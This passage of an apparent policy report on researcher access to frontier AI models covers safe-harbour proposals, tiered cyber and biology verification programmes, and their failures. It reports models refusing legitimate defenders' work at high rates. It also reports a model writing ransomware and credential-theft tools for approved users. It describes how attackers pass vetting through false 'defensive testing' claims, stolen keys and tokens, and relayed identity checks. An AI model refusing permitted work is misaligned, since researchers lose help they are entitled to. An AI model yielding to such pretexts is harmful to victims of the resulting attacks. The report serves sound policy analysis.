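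Brown and Hugging Face could do their work on a different model. Model testers often can't, because they have to test a weakness in GPT-6 Astra's safeguards on GPT-6 Astra itself. If they avoid the commercial models, they will learn most about systems that fewer people use.

### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two public promises to good-faith researchers. The idea came from computer security, where some companies promise not to sue outsiders who follow agreed rules when looking for flaws.

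The first promise, a legal safe harbour, is meant to protect researchers from lawsuits. Under US law, a company could argue that someone who tricks its model has accessed a computer without authorisation or bypassed a copyright protection. A company that adopted the proposal would treat research that follows its rules as authorised, make no copyright claim for getting around its safeguards, and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would say that the researcher had acted in good faith. A company can't promise immunity from prosecution, though, so research that produces illegal images would remain risky.

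Longpre and colleagues added a technical safe harbour because a legal promise does not help a researcher who has lost an account. Under it, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts for good-faith research, and would reinstate those it had penalised by mistake. It would also offer a transparent appeal. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests, which is the condition that might have helped Southen.

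In return, researchers would accept duties like those in existing security programmes:

- They test only the systems that the company has placed in scope.
- They report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would be illegal.
- They avoid disrupting services, destroying data or harming other users.
- If they come across other people's private data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

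The promise would cover any model behaviour, including behaviour the usage policy forbids. Most safe harbours at the time were much narrower. Those at Anthropic and Meta covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised account access, and let the company alone decide who was acting in good faith.

After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI adopted part of it in January 2024 by extending its legal safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but found the scope ambiguous. It is still ambiguous to testers, because OpenAI's usage policies prohibit attempts to defeat its safeguards. Cohere, another AI developer, already allowed deliberate attacks on its API if the tester reported any prohibited output immediately and used it only to document the result.

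Anthropic now has an appeals process, though Longpre and colleagues could not find one in early 2024. This partly meets one of the demands in their proposal, which may or may not have influenced the change. But Anthropic's own staff decide the appeals, and the appeal instructions include no exemption for research.

### Could attackers claim the same protection?

Attackers can also claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two apart is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour, though they think it is solvable. The legal promise is much safer because it protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules, which a criminal who used a model to rob a company could not do.

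Requiring users to disclose the flaws they find gives the provider some evidence that their claims alone do not. A criminal who reports a working jailbreak will probably lose it when the company fixes the flaw, so prompt reports should be far more common among researchers. But an attacker can report one jailbreak and keep a better one. The requirement also works less well for people who use the model to test something else. If log4j had found a flaw in the television, the report would have gone to Samsung, and OpenAI might never have known about it.

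Longpre and colleagues outline a process in which researchers register their project, affiliation and API key before they start. When the monitor flags an account, the company looks for a registration and may suspend the account if it finds none. If it finds one, it checks whether a recognised institution backs the researcher, whether the flagged activity fits the stated topic and dates, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. If it has doubts, it can still suspend the account but must explain them to the institution or the researcher's supervisor. The researcher can appeal, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days. Ideally, an impartial reviewer hears the appeal so that the company doesn't judge its own critics.

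They expect this to exclude the vast majority of malicious users, but they have not tested it. An institution's support is hard for an ordinary criminal to fake. It would be less useful for judging the life scientists whom Anthropic cut off in 2026, some of whom worked for real institutions on plausible projects. It would also be little help to an artist like Southen, or to log4j unless an institution vouched for the work. Of the people described above, the PhD candidate would probably qualify most easily.

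The remaining reply is that companies can judge conduct after the fact. Longpre and colleagues take this from an earlier proposal for research on social media. According to that proposal, such a safe harbour would not make misuse any easier, because the company could still act against people who break the rules. This is persuasive for research on bias or copyright, where someone falsely claiming to be a researcher could do little extra damage before the company noticed. It is unconvincing for requests for help with weapons, because withdrawing the protection later would not take back an answer the model had already given.

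A provider could promise not to ban registered researchers for testing its safeguards and still block the most dangerous answers. Some researchers, especially in biology, would find that too restrictive, but it would have spared log4j and the PhD candidate the worst of what happened to them.

To illustrate how much such a scheme could help, suppose that 80% of the 5,000 researchers in the earlier example register and follow the rules, and that 10% of the 1,000 attackers manage to do the same. The registered group then contains 4,000 researchers and 100 attackers, so about 2.4% are attackers, compared with 17% before. With the invented costs from the previous section, the provider would send registered users' risky requests to a weaker model instead of blocking them.

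The 1,000 researchers who did not register would be worse off, because the other unregistered users would include 900 attackers. A provider that knew this would treat these researchers with far more suspicion than it did before the scheme.

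## Verified access: clearing researchers in advance

Registering researchers in advance helps only if attackers find it harder to register than researchers do. Asking users to state their purpose doesn't make it harder, because attackers can lie. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. This claim was easy to make, and real penetration testers say the same thing. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic says bad actors also present dangerous biology requests as ordinary research.

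### What makes a signal useful

A government ID, a client's reference or a public record of past work can help distinguish penetration testers from attackers, because an attacker has to forge it, steal it or risk being identified. A claim of permission doesn't help if both groups make it equally often. Approval based on such credentials can be treated like any other signal, with a likelihood ratio equal to the share of attackers approved divided by the share of researchers approved.

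The next table applies two invented checks to the 1,000 attackers and 5,000 researchers from earlier. The easy check approves 80% of researchers and 10% of attackers, like the registration scheme in the previous section. The strict check approves 30% of researchers and 1% of attackers. The "after a flag" rows use the Gemini probe's likelihood ratio of about 14.

| | No check | Easy check | Strict check |
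|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers approved | | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| Attackers approved | | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that an approved user is an attacker | | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| The same after a flag | | 25% | 8% |
| Chance that any other user in these groups is an attacker | 17% | 47% | 22% |
| The same after a flag | 73% | 92% | 79% |

The same flag can therefore justify very different responses. With the invented values used earlier for warnings, blocks and bans, the provider would ban an unchecked user after this flag, but would only block the request if the user had passed the easy check. The real difference is probably smaller, because attackers who get through a check are likely to be careful enough to avoid many flags too.

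Under the easy check, lacking approval makes a user much more suspect, as with the registration scheme. The strict check excludes 3,500 researchers, so a provider that uses it has little reason to suspect users just because they lack approval.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. OpenAI describes three levels of access.

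| Level | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Nothing extra | Threat modelling, code review, patching |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | Malware analysis, incident response, assessing reported flaws |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work | Penetration testing, exploit development |

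Individual applicants must be adults on a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that makes a stolen password useless. Organisations describe their security capabilities and planned work. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. They don't get zero data retention by default.

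OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the answer to one request depends on the user's access. The user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a scanner for affected versions. For an approved user, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server.

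The user then asks to try the exploit on a live website by running a harmless command. GPT-5.5 refuses even for the approved user. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for its most trusted users, builds a tool that attacks the site, then reports that a trial on a test server succeeded.

The second request does not show that the site's owner agreed. OpenAI writes that wider access will require more confidence about who is using the model, what they are targeting and whether they have permission. Its tiers mostly address who is using the model.

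The gap between the tiers is very large for offensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
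| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removes the separate classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's own training still leads it to refuse. OpenAI designed Blue for more routine defence, so the low figure is partly intended. But Blue is the highest level an individual can apply for, so a freelance penetration tester could pass every check and still get almost none of this help.

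The top tier also allows more than it used to. In May, OpenAI listed credential theft among the activities it still blocked. One of its August examples is a request for a tool that gets around a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser, which a thief could use to get into someone's accounts. GPT-5.5-Cyber had refused the request, but GPT-5.6-Cyber provided the tool.

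### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers in October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, validating flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
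| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, describes their work, and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with one strong credential, such as full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident response teams) or a recent credit in the CVE list (a public catalogue of software flaws). A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government.

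Anthropic asks for links to public registers and says a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. This is sensible, because a CVE credit takes real work to earn and someone other than the applicant keeps the record. But a credit shows skill, and a skilled attacker can earn one too.

Other requirements protect the account after approval. Organisations with Red Team Access must run background checks, control their staff's devices and restrict outgoing network traffic. A security key makes it more likely that the person using the account is the person Anthropic checked. Owning one is poor evidence of good intent, because an attacker can buy one for the same price as a researcher.

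A penetration testing firm needs a second approval before it can use this access for clients. Its staff must operate the model themselves, and the client may see only finished work such as a report. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. It also prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent", but this rule misses malicious users who don't disclose their intent.

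Members accept closer monitoring in return for fewer blocks. Anthropic requires data retention and human review of flags by default, though organisations that already have a retention exemption for its most capable models can keep it. In April 2026, Anthropic told organisations with zero data retention that they were not eligible, according to its *Cyber Use Case*.

Anthropic has also tried limiting what users receive, which reduces the need to know who they are. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model directly. Anthropic's Claude Security product therefore runs the model in the background and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. This suits a company that wants to repair its own code, but not a researcher who needs to explore. The list would also still help an attacker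 who had somebody else's code.

### Biology, model testing and alignment research

Biology programmes rely even more on institutions. Organisations with a business agreement can request access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, and laboratories at US universities have a separate route, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in June 2026. On its application form, OpenAI asks organisations to declare whether they have misconduct policies, channels for reporting concerns, and basic controls against insider threats.

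OpenAI also gives select institutions a less restricted version of its services. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. It considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers can apply to the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, but IntuitionLabs described it as invite-only in September 2026. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't carry over to biology.

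These programmes rely on employers for part of the vetting. But the influenza researcher whom Anthropic cut off worked at a credible institution, and others worked for state-supported programmes. Working for a real employer is good evidence that someone is a scientist, but much weaker evidence of what the employer wants from the research.

These programmes are a poor fit for researchers who try to defeat a model's own safeguards. Neither company lists such testing among the uses its cybersecurity programme covers. A tester can work under contract or send jailbreaks to Anthropic through HackerOne, but someone who wants to measure thousands of failed and successful attempts needs permission for the whole experiment.

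Alignment researchers have a similar problem. If an experiment has an AI agent break into a simulated network, cybersecurity approval might unblock that part of the work. But it wouldn't lift Fable 5's restrictions on requests about building advanced AI, because Anthropic's programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards.

Exempting particular projects might suit both groups better than exempting members of a profession. Anthropic told applicants for its rare disease research grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. An AI company could likewise exempt a described set of safety experiments, for a named account and until a set date.

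### How well verification has worked

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to publish the number of applicants, approvals and refusals for its verification programmes. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that about 40 organisations were getting access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most restricted model at the time, in April 2026, but that was through a separate scheme for critical software.

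*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) is a rare account of a successful application. Helton does red team work, imitating attackers to test an organisation's defences. Claude Code had blocked a question about new settings in Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code. Anthropic approved his application within a few days.

Helton thought the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". Anthropic had warned him that it would still block ransomware, but he reports that Claude Code wrote some anyway. This is only one case, from before the current tiers, but it shows a serious weakness. If approval also loosens the safeguards on prohibited work, any attacker who gets approved can do more damage.

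The approved tasks have since become clearer. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval sent in September, covered basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work for one organisation's account.

Blocks also continue after approval. Anthropic warns members that they may still run into refusals and classifier blocks for work their tier allows. OpenAI lists several causes, including requests too ambiguous to complete safely. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported high refusal rates for many defenders across the leading models. Without block rates for approved users, outsiders can't tell how much membership helps.

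Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, and apologised for what it called its own error. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user describes losing access after more than a month. OpenAI's support staff asked the user to reapply, but the account failed the new check. Staff then said they could not restore the old approval or change the result. It is unclear whether the fault had let in people who should have failed or the second check was wrong.

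Another member had a work account that could not use the required sign-in protection. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, this person describes opening a personal account on OpenAI's advice, passing the identity check and still being refused. Users wrote these reports themselves, and people who were approved without trouble have little reason to post. But OpenAI confirms that its support staff can't overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, so a researcher it wrongly refuses may never learn what to correct.

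The most important missing data is on misuse by approved users. Neither company seems to have published how many approved users it has removed for abuse, or how much harm they did. Without this data, outsiders can't estimate what share of attackers pass the checks, which determines how strongly approval indicates that a user is legitimate.

### What European payment firms must show

EU payment law offers a precedent for making relaxed checks depend on results. Under technical standards published in 2018, a payment firm can skip the usual strong authentication for online payments it judges low-risk, but only if its fraud rate stays below a limit. The limits for online card payments are as follows.

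| Largest payment that can skip the check | Highest fraud rate allowed | Expected fraud on a payment of that size |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent online card payments divided by the value of all online card payments, including those that went through the full check. Auditors check this calculation. The firm must still screen each payment for warning signs such as unusual spending or an abnormal location. If its fraud rate rises above a limit, it must tell the regulator immediately. If the rate stays above the limit for two quarters in a row, the firm loses the exemption for payments of that size until the rate has stayed back within the limit for a full quarter.

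An equivalent rule would let an AI company relax its safeguards for approved users as long as their misuse rate stayed low enough. The company would first need a definition of misuse that an auditor could apply. The definition should distinguish a penetration tester who accidentally scans one system outside the agreed list from an extortionist.

The company would also have to find the misuse without the steady customer reports that banks get. A company that investigated less would report a lower misuse rate and keep its exemption. The rule would therefore have to require auditors to examine a random sample of approved accounts, including ones no monitor had flagged, and give police and victims a way to report cases.

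It would also need enough users. Suppose the limit were one misused account in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, a company would need about 3,000 approved accounts with no misuse, and it would have to be certain of detecting any that occurred. If it detected only half of all misuse, it would need about 6,000 accounts. Finding no misuse at 40 organisations would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

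European law sets stricter limits for larger payments, so the expected loss stays small. By the same reasoning, a tier that allowed 100 times as much harm should have a limit on its misuse rate 100 times lower. If the limit were one in 1,000 for basic defensive access, it would be one in 100,000 for that tier, and proving compliance would take about 300,000 approved accounts. Anthropic caps Specialized Access at 25 users per organisation, so no realistic programme would have that many. A rule based on misuse rates could work for the lower tiers, but for the highest tier companies would still have to rely on limiting what each user can do and watching them closely.

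A misuse limit alone would encourage companies to approve almost nobody, because an AI company may lose little by refusing an independent researcher, whereas a payment firm loses fees when it turns away honest customers. The rule should also require companies to publish an estimate of how many legitimate applicants they refuse, which auditors could produce by rechecking a sample of refusals.

### How attackers can obtain trusted status

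Stealing an approved account is probably easier than earning approval. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media outlets in spring 2026 using only stolen API keys. The attacker's software rotated between the keys to blend in with their owners' traffic. If a stolen key belonged to an approved security firm, the provider would expect to see it used for attacks.

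Short-lived keys limit this damage. The criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other companies would have had at most seven days under Anthropic's current rule for Defense Access. From 15 December 2026, members can't use API keys at all. Thieves can still steal session tokens, which keep users signed in. One criminal scheme offered discounted AI access to trick people into installing malware that repeatedly copied new tokens from their computers.

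Criminals can also defeat identity checks. A Russian-speaking group described in Anthropic's case studies sent victims to imitation websites that passed the victims' details to a real verification service. The victims completed a genuine check with their own documents, and the group captured the approved session. The same group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Anthropic also reports that some groups target trusted access programmes.

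A reseller could use one fraudulent approval to sell access to many customers, which is why both companies forbid members from sharing access. Stricter safeguards on ordinary accounts would also make approved ones more valuable to steal or sell. The share of attackers among approved users could therefore rise even if the checks stayed the same.

Some attackers have real credentials. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as computing students. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. The group found previously unknown flaws in security products and tested them in its own lab, as an honest researcher would, while also attacking real organisations. An applicant with this background could look like a promising junior researcher.

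The extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 is an even harder case. The attacker said the payments came from two companies they had broken into and extorted, and also appeared to study other people's bounty reports to prepare attacks. If the claim is true, each payment was evidence of useful security work. A reviewer who treated a bounty record as proof of good faith would have judged this attacker safer.

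People can also change after approval. An employee with Red Team Access might attack a former client, just as the insiders in corporate studies misused valid logins. Background checks cover only past conduct, so providers have to keep monitoring approved users.

Confirming permission for each target would deal with several of these failures. Anthropic already makes some applicants prove that they control a cloud account by running a command in it. A penetration tester's client could prove control of its systems in a similar way and authorise one tester for two weeks. Someone who stole the tester's account could then attack only that client. The method wouldn't stop someone from building an exploit and using it elsewhere. It would also need an exception for bug bounties, where companies publish the permitted targets instead.

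### Who gets left out

Demanding stronger evidence favours people with an institution behind them. An independent penetration tester can't get Red Team Access or apply for Daybreak Red, whatever their record. A new firm has to wait a year for its registration to qualify unless it has one of the stronger credentials. Students and junior researchers have had the least time to earn certificates or public credits, and providers block some of the work they would do to earn them.

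Foreign researchers can fail vetting for reasons unrelated to their conduct. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. In October, Anthropic said it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable for powerful capabilities, since an honest researcher may not be able to refuse a government's order. But screening on these grounds does little to distinguish between researchers in the same country, and it leaves defenders there with weaker tools.

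Members also give up privacy. Researchers who publish under a pseudonym have to reveal their identity to the provider. Retained prompts may describe unfixed flaws, which would make the provider's records valuable to a thief. Some careful researchers will decide not to apply, so providers should not assume that users who want privacy are dishonest.

Strict checks are most justified where one approved attacker could do enormous damage, such as in tests of power grids or work on dangerous pathogens. They are much less justified for malware analysis and for reproducing flaws that are already public, because many attackers can get that help elsewhere and a company can withdraw access after the first sign of abuse. Both companies now admit individuals for this work after an identity check, which seems worth the extra risk.

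The conflict of interest is hardest to resolve when a company controls access for researchers who test its own models. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI judges whether an applicant will strengthen the wider security community. If either company applied the same terms to model testers, it would decide who could study its own failures, and it would be hard to tell whether a refusal was retaliation.

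In cybersecurity, Anthropic already accepts credentials from outside bodies such as FIRST. Model testers have no equally established body to vouch for them. A university consortium or public AI safety institute could check testers once and vouch for them to several companies. A company could still refuse a tester or suspend an account after evidence of harm, but it would have to give its reasons to the body that vouched for the tester.
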